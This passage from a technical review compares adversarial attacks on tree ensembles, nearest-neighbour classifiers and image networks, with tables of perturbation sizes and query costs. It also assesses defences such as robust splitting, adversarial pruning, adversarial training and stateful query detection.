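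Each search takes ten halvings to locate its threshold to within 0.001. Including the end points and the six cells, the attacker makes at most 40 queries. The attacker can then run an exact region-based attack on the copy, which gives 0.02 for P and 0.05 for Q, to within the same precision. The copy may apply its tests in a different order from the real tree, but this doesn't matter as long as it gives the same labels.

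The attacker was lucky to choose the lines they did. Along x2 = 0.5, the label is A on both sides of x1 = 0.5, so a search there would have found no boundary. If the service also returned a confidence value that differed from leaf to leaf, the attacker could detect the move from one A leaf to the other. With labels alone, they can never rule out a small region between the points they have tried.

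The method also needs many queries when inputs have many features. For one MNIST digit, testing both ends of every pixel's range takes 1,568 queries before any binary search begins. The method finds only thresholds that changing a single pixel can reveal, and the attacker may have to repeat the process for many leaves.

Ensembles are even harder to copy because when an input crosses a threshold in one tree, the total score changes but the label usually stays the same. An attacker who sees only labels can't detect those crossings, so any copy built from labels will miss some thresholds. A region-based attack on the copy can then return changes that fail on the target or are larger than necessary. The attacker can detect a failure with one query to the target, but can't establish with any single query that a smaller change would have worked.

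## Which attack finds the smallest change, and at what cost?

An attacker who can read the whole model can find the smallest changes, since no attack beats an exact region-based one and the best approximations often come close. An attacker who sees only labels has to choose between smaller changes and fewer queries. In direct comparisons on nearest-neighbour classifiers, boundary-based attacks usually find smaller changes than substitute attacks do. But they need hundreds or thousands of queries for every input, while a substitute attack makes most of its queries once, to train the substitute.

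### Nearest neighbours and single trees

Yang and colleagues tested attacks on nine two-class datasets, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. For each classifier, they took 100 inputs that it labelled correctly and averaged the ℓ∞ size of the changes each attack found. On one-nearest-neighbour classifiers and single decision trees, the exact region-based attack finds the true minimum. The table shows how many times larger the other attacks' average changes were.

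| Target | Attack | What the attacker uses | Best dataset | Median | Worst dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Direct | Training data | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | Boundary-based | Labels | 1.4 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | Kernel substitute | Training data | 1.5 | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| Decision tree | Boundary-based | Labels | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Decision tree | 2016 leaf search | The tree | 1.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

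The kernel substitute is the smoothed nearest-neighbour classifier described in the previous section. Yang and colleagues built it from the target's own training data, which an outsider wouldn't have, and attacked it with projected gradient descent. It still did worse than the boundary-based attack on seven of the nine datasets, and on eight when the target used three neighbours. The direct attack, which has no substitute and moves the input towards the nearest training points of the other class, beat the kernel substitute on eight. Part of the gap may come from projected gradient descent, which looks for the most damaging change within a budget rather than the smallest change that works.

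On decision trees, the 2016 leaf search needed larger changes than the boundary-based attack on eight of the nine datasets, although it uses the tree's structure and the boundary-based attack uses only labels. Its worst result was on covtype, a dataset of forest types, where it needed an average change of 0.254, compared with 0.083 for the boundary-based attack and a minimum of 0.051. Access to the tree helps the leaf search little because it measures distance in branches rather than by the size of the change.

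On these trees, the boundary-based attack's average change was at most twice the minimum. Local traps therefore did far less harm than in the two-feature tree, where a search could end 20 times too far away. Some individual results may still have been much worse than the average.

On random forests, Yang and colleagues considered the exact attacks infeasible, so they could only compare the approximate region-based attack with the boundary-based one. The region-based attack found smaller changes on five datasets and larger ones on three. The two tied at 0.250 on the digits 1 and 7, though the paper's text counts this as a loss for the region-based attack. The region-based attack did worst on one pair of clothing classes, where it found a change of 0.246 and the boundary-based attack found one of 0.188. Full access to the forest and its training data gave the attacker only a slight advantage,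 and neither attack's results show how close it came to the smallest possible change.

They did not run a substitute-model attack against the trees or forests. They also compressed each image to 25 features, so their image distances don't measure changes to individual pixels.

### Boosted trees

*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* has the most complete measurements on boosted trees. It compares the leaf-tuple attack, which changes one tree's leaf at a time, with four others: two boundary-based attacks, the approximate region-based attack, and Cube. Cube, a random search by Andriushchenko and Hein, moves a few features at a time to the edge of their permitted range and keeps changes that push the ensemble's score towards another class, so it needs scores as well as labels.

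The mixed-integer programme of Kantchelian and colleagues finds the exact minimum change. In the table below, the columns for the other attacks show how many times larger their average ℓ∞ changes were than this minimum.

| Dataset | Exact minimum | Time for exact attack | Leaf-tuple | Cube | HopSkipJump | Sign-OPT | Approximate region-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.222 | 0.013 s | 1.1 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
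| diabetes | 0.056 | 0.084 s | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| MNIST, 2 and 6 only | 0.065 | 28.7 s | 1.5 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 7.4 | 15 |
| ijcnn | 0.031 | 6.6 s | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| MNIST | 0.014 | 375 s | 2.1 | 4.0 | 8.4 | 14 | 70 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.013 | 15 min | 2.2 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 12 | 47 |
| webspam | 0.0008 | 27.5 s | 1.3 | 3.8 | 29 | 16 | 64 |
| covtype | 0.028 | 10 min | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
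| HIGGS | 0.004 | 52 min | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 25 |

The MNIST model has 200 trees for each of the ten digits. Its minimal perturbation averages between three and four steps on a scale of 255 brightness steps. The leaf-tuple attack found perturbations of about 7 steps, HopSkipJump about 30 and Sign-OPT about 50. The paper reports these as 2.07, 8.36 and 13.93 times the minimum. Those ratios are too precise. The minimum is rounded to 0.014 of the brightness range, so the last ratio could be anything from 13.4 to 14.5. On the slower datasets, including MNIST, the exact results also cover only 50 inputs, compared with 500 for most of the other attacks.

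The leaf-tuple attack took 0.237 seconds per MNIST digit, about 1,600 times faster than the exact attack. On HIGGS, it found the smallest change, to the precision reported, and ran about 87,000 times faster. On breast-cancer, the exact attack took only 0.013 seconds, so an attacker who has the model would have no reason to approximate.

The approximate region-based attack was competitive on the forests of Yang and colleagues but did very badly here. Its average change on MNIST was 0.983, nearly the full range from black to white. One would expect this if the regions around training points are tiny in such a large ensemble.

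Zhang and colleagues also attacked random forests, this time measuring ℓ2 distances. On eight datasets, the leaf-tuple attack's changes were at most 7% larger than the minimum, and the exact attack took between 0.008 and 30 seconds per input. Exact attacks on forests are therefore sometimes practical, regardless of their worst-case running time.

On the MNIST trees of Zhang and colleagues, the exact minimum ℓ2 distance averages 0.043. In 2018, Cheng and colleagues' OPT attack levelled off at about 0.55 on boosted trees trained on MNIST, which is about 13 times as far. The two models may differ, but the size of the gap suggests that the attack had got stuck far from the minimum. The ranking of the boundary-based attacks also depends on the norm. On Zhang and colleagues' MNIST trees, Sign-OPT found a smaller ℓ2 change than HopSkipJump (1.20 against 1.45), but a much larger ℓ∞ change.

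Zhang and colleagues ran every attack on a local copy of the model with 20 processor threads, so their running times don't show how much time or how many queries an outsider would need. They report 200 queries per step for Sign-OPT and 100 to 632 for HopSkipJump, but no totals per input. The running time for HopSkipJump on MNIST is also uncertain. It is 1.8 seconds in the paper's introduction and 28.7 seconds in its results, with a note that the times fluctuated.

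### Queries per adversarial example

Papernot and colleagues used 800 queries to train substitutes, then used the substitutes to alter 10,000 digits, an average of 0.08 queries per digit. A boundary-based attack needs new queries for each input. Chen and colleagues reported results for one such attack, HopSkipJump, at 1,000 to 20,000 queries per image.

The figure of 0.08 leaves out failures and checks. Suppose the attacker spends S queries on training, alters N inputs, and uses one more query per input to see whether the example works. If a share p of them transfer, the average cost per success is

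(S + N) / (p·N).

A boundary-based attack that uses b queries per input costs b per success. The substitute is therefore cheaper when

N > S / (p·b − 1).

The table uses p = 0.89, roughly the rate against Google's classifier after 800 queries. The other two numbers of training queries come from plain augmentation with six passes and from the generator-based attack on Azure.

| Inputs altered | Trained with 800 queries | Trained with 6,400 queries | Trained with 20 million queries | Boundary-based attack |
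|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 7,192 | 22.5 million | 1,000 to 20,000 |
| 10 | 91 | 720 | 2.2 million | 1,000 to 20,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 73 | 225,000 | 1,000 to 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2,248 | 1,000 to 20,000 |

On average, a substitute trained with 800 queries takes slightly fewer queries than a boundary search that uses 1,000 per input, even if the attacker alters only one input. A substitute trained with 6,400 queries takes fewer from the eighth input onward, and one trained with 20 million takes fewer only if the attacker alters more than 22,000 inputs. An attacker with only one input to alter has an 11% chance of getting nothing from the substitute.

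The perturbations also differ in size. The 800-query attacks changed each pixel by up to 0.3, which on an MNIST digit can produce an ℓ2 norm as high as 8.4, while HopSkipJump's median ℓ2 norm on an MNIST network was 2.46 after 1,000 queries. On the boosted trees above, an ε of 0.3 would be about 21 times the minimal perturbation, compared with 8.4 times for HopSkipJump.

If an adversarial example made with a substitute model fails on the target, the attacker learns only that that change doesn't work. Once a boundary-based attack has a starting point with the wrong label, it always returns an adversarial example, but there may be another with a smaller change.

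An attacker can use a few more queries to shrink the change in a transferred example by searching the line between it and the original. Eight halvings shrink an interval of 0.3 to about 0.001. With 800 training queries and 10,000 inputs, this raises the average from 1.2 to about 9 queries per success. In the two-feature tree, the linear substitute moves P by 0.1 to (0.58, 0.20), which the tree labels B, and the line search reduces the change to 0.02. The search can't correct a poor direction, so if the example lies across the wrong boundary, the result is still too far from the original.

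### A substitute trained on a forest's answers

The Amazon and Google experiments don't show how well a substitute works on a tree ensemble. Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran a more relevant test in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*. They trained a random forest of 200 trees to separate malicious from harmless Windows programs, using 30 features per file from the public EMBER2018 dataset. They then trained a small neural network on the forest's labels and tested the network's adversarial examples on the forest.

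The substitute classified 74.0% of test files correctly, compared with 88.2% for the forest. The table shows the percentage of altered files that the forest misclassified. Here ε is measured in standard deviations of each feature.

| ε | Fast gradient sign method | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.9 | 16.0 |
| 0.05 | 32.1 | 27.8 |
| 0.10 | 45.4 | 36.2 |
| 0.15 | 52.9 | 43.7 |
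| 0.20 | 52.7 | 45.2 |

These percentages include the 11.8% of files that the forest misclassified before any change, so the attack added about 7 percentage points at ε = 0.01 and about 41 at ε = 0.15. This is good evidence that a query-trained substitute can fool a forest, although the substitute was a fairly poor classifier. A comparison with random changes of the same size would show how much the substitute contributed.

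If the substitute learned from all 9,693 training files, the attack used about eight queries for each of the 1,195 test files. That is far fewer than a boundary-based attack normally needs, but the classifier still labeled nearly half the test files correctly at the attack's best setting.

Alevcan and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that projected gradient descent transfers less well because it overfits the substitute. They report each method's success rate on the forest and the ratio of that rate to its success rate on the substitute. Dividing the forest rate by the ratio gives a success rate of about 66% on the substitute for both methods at every ε, so projected gradient descent had no advantage there to lose in transfer. Its changes were also about 21% smaller in ℓ2 norm, which would make them less likely to cross a tree's thresholds.

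Other researchers use transfer to test a forest they trained themselves. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) attacks a random forest with examples made on a convolutional network. This reasonably models an attacker who lacks access to the forest, but it is a weak test of the forest's robustness. A forest could resist every example from one network and still misclassify an input after a very small change, which someone with the full model could search for directly.

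### The missing comparison

A search found no published experiment that ran substitute, boundary-based and region-based attacks on the same tree ensemble. In the closest studies, Yang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues left out substitute attacks, and Alevcan and colleagues tested only transfer attacks. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier attack that trains substitutes for trees with yes-or-no inputs, but they compare only attacks on general ensembles.

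For the two-feature tree, we can calculate the average perturbation over all the inputs it labels A. The minimum is 0.19, and following the linear substitute from the previous section takes 0.28. A boundary-based attack that settles at the closest point of one of the B rectangles needs 0.19 if it always finds the nearer rectangle and 0.40 if it always finds the farther one. So even on this tree, the ranking of the two label-only attacks depends on where the boundary search starts.

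### When a failed attack makes trees look robust

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, a July 2026 study of phishing and network intrusion detectors, shows how much a robustness score can depend on the attack. The study's robustness index is the classifier's average accuracy as ε rises from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations. If the index equals the accuracy on unaltered inputs, the attack had no effect.

| Dataset | Model | Unaltered accuracy | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
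|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
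| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

The last three datasets contain records of network traffic. According to ZOO, XGBoost is almost perfectly robust on phishing data and more robust than the random forest. Square Attack reverses that ranking. (The scores of 0.372 and 0.769 quoted in the previous section come from another part of the same paper.)

ZOO fails because its small test changes rarely move the input to a different leaf of the decision tree. The output then stays the same, so most of its gradient estimates are zero. Square Attack makes larger random changes, which can move the input to a different leaf.

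More queries didn't help ZOO on the phishing data, where raising its number of steps from 20 to 200 left XGBoost's index at 0.920. By the paper's formula, ZOO with 20 steps already used 980 queries per input at each ε, while Square Attack used 150. On UNSW-NB15, measuring more features per step lowered the index from 0.964 to 0.852, still far above Square Attack's 0.299. Over five random seeds, the average gap between the two attacks on XGBoost was 0.53 to 0.58 on every dataset.

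The forest's figures are less reliable. The paper gives its ZOO score on UNSW-NB15 as 0.806 in one place and 0.949 in another.

HopSkipJump was the only one of the three attacks to use only labels. It ran for eight rounds with 20 sampled directions each, and the study tested it on 120 inputs instead of 300. Its high scores on UNSW-NB15 and HIKARI-2021 may therefore reflect its small query budget, so they are weak evidence that trees resist an attacker who sees only labels but can make several thousand queries.

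### Changes that the data allow

An attack can change each pixel of an image independently and still produce a valid image, but changing the values in a table row independently may make them inconsistent. For example, if a network record lists 10 packets and 5,000 bytes, the average packet size must be 500 bytes. An attack that changes only the average, to 600, produces a record that no real traffic could generate.

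Djilani and colleagues built such constraints into their attack. Their credit data had 28 features and 9 constraints, their phishing data had 63 features and 14 constraints, and their hospital data had 186 features and 31 constraints. The gradient part of the attack turns each constraint into a penalty that grows the more an input violates it, and repairs the input after every step. The genetic search aims to satisfy the constraints as well as to get a wrong label and keep the change small.

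Constraints can only increase the minimal perturbation, because they remove some of the attacker's options. If C is the set of valid inputs, then

min { ‖x̃ − x‖ : f(x̃) ≠ f(x) and x̃ in C } ≥ ρ(f, x).

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* enforces no such constraints and calls its scores upper bounds on how hard a realistic attack would be. But ignoring constraints makes an attack easier, which tends to lower the scores, while a weak search tends to raise them. The scores could therefore be too high or too low.

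The malware experiment has a similar limitation, because its 52.9% error rate comes from altered lists of features rather than working malware. These features include the number of sections in a file and statistics about the file's bytes. Changing one feature in a real program may change others or stop the program from working.

Adversarial examples can transfer even when they must be valid inputs. Djilani and colleagues also made constrained examples on tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on synthetic tables and classify new rows by reading labelled examples, without further training. The resulting transfer attacks were competitive with those from conventional substitutes and sometimes stronger. An attacker with labelled rows could therefore skip most of the work of building a substitute.

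A high success rate on valid inputs is a poor measure of robustness if the changes can be large. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi et al., 2025) reports success rates of 95.7% to 100% on decision trees, random forests and XGBoost with an attack that respects feature constraints. The paper describes the attack as label-only, but the attack ranks features by SHAP values, which estimate each feature's contribution to a prediction. An outsider would need many more queries to compute these values. The results include the number of iterations, at most ten, but not the number of queries or the size of the changes, so we can't tell whether this attack uses fewer queries than HopSkipJump or finds smaller changes.

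## Which defences hold against which attack?

Hiding a classifier's gradient stops attacks that need it, but not substitute-model attacks, which use the substitute's gradient instead. Training the classifier to be robust can make every kind of attack harder. Monitoring queries can expose a boundary-based attack, which sends thousands of similar inputs, but there is little to detect if the attacker trained a substitute without querying the classifier.

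### Why a substitute defeats gradient masking

Gradient masking removes a classifier's useful gradients but leaves its decision boundary roughly where it was. Papernot and colleagues argue that this approach has a general flaw, because the classifier is still sensitive to the same input changes and an attacker can find them by other means.

For example, suppose a target with one feature gives class B the probability σ(1000·(x − 0.5)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). At x = 0.3 the label is A, and the gradient of the loss is about 10⁻⁸⁴. 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the fast gradient sign method doesn't change x. An attacker who sees only labels can learn that A changes to B near 0.5, and might fit the smoother substitute σ(10·(x − 0.5)). The gradient of its loss at 0.3 is about 1.2, so the same method raises x. With ε = 0.25, x becomes 0.55, which the target classifies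 as B.

Defensive distillation masks gradients in a similar way. The defender trains one network, then trains another on the first one's softened class probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how soft these are. Papernot and colleagues tested distilled MNIST networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. The fast gradient sign method failed when computed on the distilled network, but succeeded at every temperature when computed on a substitute trained from labels. They suggest that distillation shrinks the gradients near the training points, while the undistilled substitute keeps the gradients the attack needs.

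### Adversarial training and the size of the change

In adversarial training, the defender adds altered inputs with their correct labels to the training data. Papernot and colleagues did this on MNIST, using the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.15 for one network and 0.3 for another. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded after this training.

| Training ε | Attack ε | Made on the target, tested on the target | Made on the substitute, tested on the target | Made on the substitute, tested on the substitute |
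|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12 | 38.54 | 94.91 |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29 | 71.25 | 99.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.31 | 93.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56 | 10.30 | 99.48 |

When the target was trained on changes of size 0.15, the substitute attack succeeded more often than the attack that used the target's own gradient. Someone with full access to the target could also train a substitute, so full access can't be a disadvantage, and the direct attack must have followed a misleading gradient. Training on changes of size 0.3 sharply reduced the substitute attack's success, even when the attacker made larger changes than those used in training.

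The substitutes themselves stayed easy to fool, so copying a robust target's labels didn't make the copies robust.

Papernot and colleagues also tried adversarial training on Google's service, which misclassified 100% of the altered digits afterwards. This is weak evidence against the defence, because they couldn't generate new adversarial examples at every training step on the service.

The 1.31% result is promising but narrow, since both the training and the attack used a single gradient step. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) trained an MNIST network on single-step examples with a random starting step. It classified over 90% of such examples correctly, but only 18.0% of those made with 20 steps of projected gradient descent. They also point out that rounding MNIST pixels to black or white gives about as much robustness as multi-step adversarial training,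 so success on MNIST may not carry over to photographs.

### Training on other models' adversarial examples

Tramèr and colleagues explain that single-step training can fail because a network can lower its training loss without becoming robust, by bending its loss surface near each image so that a single gradient step does little harm. They found this in an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet. Its gradients pointed in poor directions but were larger on average than an ordinary network's (0.17 compared with 0.10), so gradient masking doesn't require a flat loss.

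Ensemble adversarial training is a defence that takes some of its adversarial examples from other, already trained networks. Adversarial examples make up half of each training batch, and their source switches at random between the network being trained and the fixed networks. Training can't weaken the fixed networks' attacks, so the network has to learn to resist them.

The table shows error rates with ε = 16/256. The last column gives the highest error rate from 20 transfer attacks, made on networks not used in the training.

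| Network | Training | Unaltered images | Single-step attack on itself | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3 | Single-step adversarial | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, two fixed networks | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, three fixed networks | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
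| Inception ResNet v2 | Single-step adversarial | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ensemble, two fixed networks | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

The worst transfer attack raised the last network's error only 6.8 percentage points above its error on unaltered images. This is a suitable test against substitutes trained elsewhere, but it doesn't cover an attacker who queries the target, a case that Tramèr and colleagues left to future work. The defence failed against an attacker with full access to the model, whose multi-step attacks worked about as well as they did against a network given single-step training.

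A defence can have high average accuracy and still fail badly against particular attacks. In a 2017 competition, the winning defence averaged 95.3% accuracy but fell to 11.8% against some attacks. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy altered images at random before passing them to a network trained by Tramèr and colleagues, and its accuracy never fell below 53.6%.

### Current robust image classifiers

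*RobustBlack* tested stronger robust ImageNet networks with ε = 4/255. The three substitute-based attacks in the table fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 81% to 90% of the time, but succeeded far less often on two robust networks.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Robust ResNet-50 | Robust Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | Ordinary substitute | 2.92% | 1.03% |
| BASES | Ordinary substitutes and queries | 2.83% | 1.26% |
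| TREMBA | Ordinary substitutes and queries | 3.56% | 1.25% |
| Square Attack | Queries | 16.05% | 8.65% |
| AutoAttack | The full model | 43.84% | 25.98% |

The robust networks still have many adversarial examples that the substitute attacks miss but AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, finds. The defence for Swin-L, a large vision transformer, combined adversarial training with extensive pretraining and data augmentation.

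Attackers can do better against robust models by using robust substitutes, which raised the success rate of BASES on Swin-L from 1.26% to 12.55%. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, robust substitutes lowered success rates by an average of 35 percentage points, which matches the earlier results on CIFAR-10. Defenders who publish robust models also give attackers better substitutes for attacking other robust models.

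One defence that pairs a robust network with an ordinary one ranked second against AutoAttack but did worse than older robust networks against several transfer attacks. *RobustBlack* suggests that adversarial examples made on ordinary substitutes exploit the ordinary network in the pair.

### Robust splitting

Decision trees need different defences, because they have no gradient to use in training. An ordinary tree-building algorithm picks the test that best separates the classes, even if many training points lie just beside the threshold. Robust splitting, which Chen, Zhang, Boning and Hsieh introduced in 2019, takes those points into account:

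1. For each possible threshold, find the training points within ε of it.
2. Assume an attacker can move each of these points to either side, and work out how badly that could mix the classes.
3. Choose the test with the best worst-case result.
4. Repeat the process on each branch.

Suppose a node holds five points from class A and five from class B. A test on x1 separates the classes perfectly, but six of the ten points lie within ε of its threshold. A test on x2 puts one point on the wrong side, but no point lies within ε of its threshold. An ordinary tree picks x1, while robust splitting picks x2 because an attacker could push six points across the x1 threshold and none across the x2 threshold.

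Checking every possible arrangement takes too long, so some versions approximate the worst case. The procedure also protects each test separately and doesn't search for the attack that would harm the finished tree most.

### Adversarial pruning

Yang and colleagues change the training data instead of the training algorithm. Their method, adversarial pruning, has four steps:

1. Choose a radius r.
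2. Link every pair of training points that have different labels and are no more than 2r apart.
3. Remove the fewest points needed to break all the links.
4. Train any classifier on the remaining points.

With two classes, a standard matching algorithm finds the smallest set of points to remove. With three or more, finding it is NP-hard, but a greedy method removes at most twice as many as necessary.

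For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier with one feature and r = 0.1 might have A points at 0.10, 0.35 and 0.45, and B points at 0.50, 0.80 and 0.90. The B point at 0.50 is within 0.2 of two A points, and removing it leaves no A and B points that close together. The boundary moves from 0.475 to 0.625, so the minimal perturbation for the A point at 0.45 rises from 0.025 to 0.175. However, a new B input at 0.50 is now misclassified as A.

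If a nearest-neighbour classifier uses the same norm as the pruning, changing its prediction at any remaining training point takes a perturbation of at least r, since any input less than r from that point is more than r from every training point of another class. Trees have no such guarantee, because two points can be far apart in one feature while the tree tests another.

The method approximates what Yang and colleagues call the r-optimal classifier, which maximises the probability of being both correct and robust:

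P[ f(x) = y and ρ(f, x) ≥ r ].

When r = 0, this is the most accurate classifier possible. For larger r, the robust parts of different classes must lie at least 2r apart, and pruning imposes the same separation on the training data.

### How much did the tree defences help?

Yang and colleagues compared both defences with retraining on adversarial examples, on the same nine datasets they used for their attacks. The table shows the average change needed to fool each defended classifier as a multiple of the change needed without the defence. Each cell gives the range, with the median in brackets. A figure below 1 means the defence made the classifier easier to fool.

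| Classifier | Retraining | Robust splitting | Adversarial pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 0.85–2.36 (1.11) | 1.09–5.86 (2.33) | 1.19–4.51 (2.37) |
| Random forest | 0.87–1.19 (1.03) | 0.92–1.92 (1.12) | 1.04–3.59 (1.77) |
| One nearest neighbour | 0.61–1.05 (0.83) | Does not apply | 1.19–4.69 (2.59) |

The results for single trees and nearest neighbours are strong evidence because they come from the exact region-based attack, which no other attack can beat.

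The forest results are weaker evidence because they come from the approximate attack, which relies on nearby training points. If the attack searches only the pruned data, the nearest points of another class may be gone, so the measured distance could rise even if the forest is no more robust.

These multiples also don't measure lost accuracy, because they cover only inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Yang and colleagues used r = 0.3 on features scaled from 0 to 1, so after pruning, points of different classes were at least 0.6 apart.

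### Why retraining often failed

Retraining lowered robustness on three of the nine datasets for single trees, three for forests and eight for one-nearest-neighbour classifiers. The small nearest-neighbour example shows how this can happen. Before pruning, its boundary is at 0.475. An attack moves the A point at 0.45 to 0.476 and the B point at 0.50 to 0.474. Retraining adds both altered points with their original labels, so the order is now:

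| Position | 0.450 | 0.474 | 0.476 | 0.500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | A | B | A | B |

There are now three boundaries. The one nearest to the A point at 0.45 is at 0.462, so the minimal perturbation for that point has fallen from 0.025 to 0.012. Retraining has put points of each class inside the other's region, which is the opposite of what pruning does.

Decision trees can form extra boundaries in the same way if they add tests to separate the new points. A neural network behaves differently because each training example adjusts parameters that affect its output on many other inputs.

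### Recent work on robust trees

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, compared several robust training methods on six datasets. They checked the results with the exact mixed-integer programme, so the accuracies under attack hold for any attacker limited to the same ε. The largest differences were on a fraud dataset, with ε = 0.000152:

| Model | Unaltered accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Training time |
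|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.32 s |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 0.76 | 0.03 | 2.2 s |
| GROOT forest | 0.77 | 0.76 | 2.5 s |
| Forest with robust splitting | 0.76 | 0.73 | 2.2 s |
| Boosted trees with robust splitting | 0.74 | 0.41 | 3.1 s |
| Robust Boost | 0.78 | 0.78 | 2,823 s |

GROOT, a later form of robust splitting, efficiently finds the best local test. Robust Boost builds robustness into the boosting process. GROOT was nearly as robust as Robust Boost here and trained about 1,100 times faster.

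This dataset isn't typical. On Adult, a set of census records, the ordinary forest lost only one point of accuracy under attack, so robust training had almost nothing to improve. Gerlach and colleagues also warn that a model can appear robust by usually predicting the most common class, because small changes to the input won't alter that prediction. High accuracy under attack is therefore convincing evidence of robustness only if the model still recognises the rarer class.

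### Mixed ensembles

Some recent defences combine different kinds of classifier, in the hope that one attack won't fool them all. *SHIELD-IDS* (Zaman and Shahzad, 2026) adds two boosted-tree models to an ensemble that detects network intrusions. The system screens out unusual inputs, then smooths the features and takes a vote among six classifiers.

Under attack, the full system was 84.5% accurate, compared with 72.0% for an undefended neural network. The paper calls this a gain of 17.4 percentage points, but it is 12.5 points, or 17.4% in relative terms. An undefended support vector machine was more accurate, at 86.5%. The support vector machine's precision of 0.7482 and F1 score of 0.8024 match, to four digits, the class-weighted scores of a classifier that always predicts the most common label. The full system therefore seems to have been less accurate than a classifier that always predicts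 that label.

The attacks were also unsuitable for testing the whole system. Zaman and Shahzad used the fast gradient sign method against the neural network and ZOO against the random forest, and ZOO often fails on trees. An attacker facing the full system would look for changes that still produce a wrong vote after screening and smoothing.

Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, train ten classifiers on different sets of features and answer each query with a random selection of them. A query-based attack succeeded every time against the original support vector machine and 32.49% of the time against the ensemble. Without the random selection, the rate was 35.63%, so randomness contributed little.

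That experiment used 600 synthetic points and only one attack. The attack relies on binary search, so it may have been too weak against a classifier whose answers vary. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues didn't test a substitute model, which could learn the ensemble's typical answer from many noisy labels.

### What query monitoring can see

The owner of a classifier can also look for attacks in the queries it receives. The attacks leave very different patterns:

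| Attack | Queries to the target | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary-based | Often thousands per input | Many near-copies of one input |
| Substitute trained on the target's labels | Hundreds or thousands in advance, then about one per input | Synthetic variations on many inputs |
| Substitute trained elsewhere | About one per input | Separate altered inputs |
| Region-based, with the full model | About one per input | Separate altered inputs |

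Attacks can also differ greatly in how far apart their queries are. When HopSkipJump is at an ℓ2 distance of 2.46 from an MNIST digit, its test queries are only about 0.003 from the current image. Jacobian-based augmentation with λ = 0.1 can place a new input up to 2.8 from its source image. A detector set to find near-copies could easily miss these augmented inputs.

A stateful detector keeps a record of earlier queries. The version in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) stores k queries and measures their average distance from each new one. If that distance falls below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and clears its record, so it can raise at most one alarm every k + 1 queries.

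*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports at least 200 detections on average before an attack found an adversarial example. If the service closed an account after each detection, the attacker would need about 200 accounts per example. *Blacklight* (2020) compares short fingerprints of the queries. It detected all five query-based attacks in its tests, and it flagged more than 96% of the queries from every attack except the slower Boundary Attack. When it rejected the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

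Those results apply to standard attacks. Attackers who adapt to a detector can weaken it, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) notes that some label-only attacks bypass *Blacklight*.

False alarms also limit how strict a detector can be. Successive images from a security camera are nearly identical, so a similarity detector may flag an innocent user. On a service with a million legitimate queries a day, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 false alarms. Another approach flags accounts that send many queries near the decision boundary, but by the time an attacker has sent enough to be flagged, the attack may be close to success.

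Rate limits slow boundary-based attacks much more than substitute-model attacks. With a limit of 100 queries a day, a boundary search that needs 10,000 queries takes 100 days for each input. Training a substitute with 800 queries takes eight days, after which the attacker can test up to 100 altered inputs a day. Papernot and colleagues point out that attackers can also spread their queries among several users.

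If the attacker trains the substitute elsewhere, a detector has to recognise the attack from a single altered input. Gerlach and colleagues cite detection rates above 80% on image datasets and up to 98% on tabular ones, with few false positives. They expect large changes to be easier to detect, which would hurt substitute attacks that rely on a large ε to transfer.
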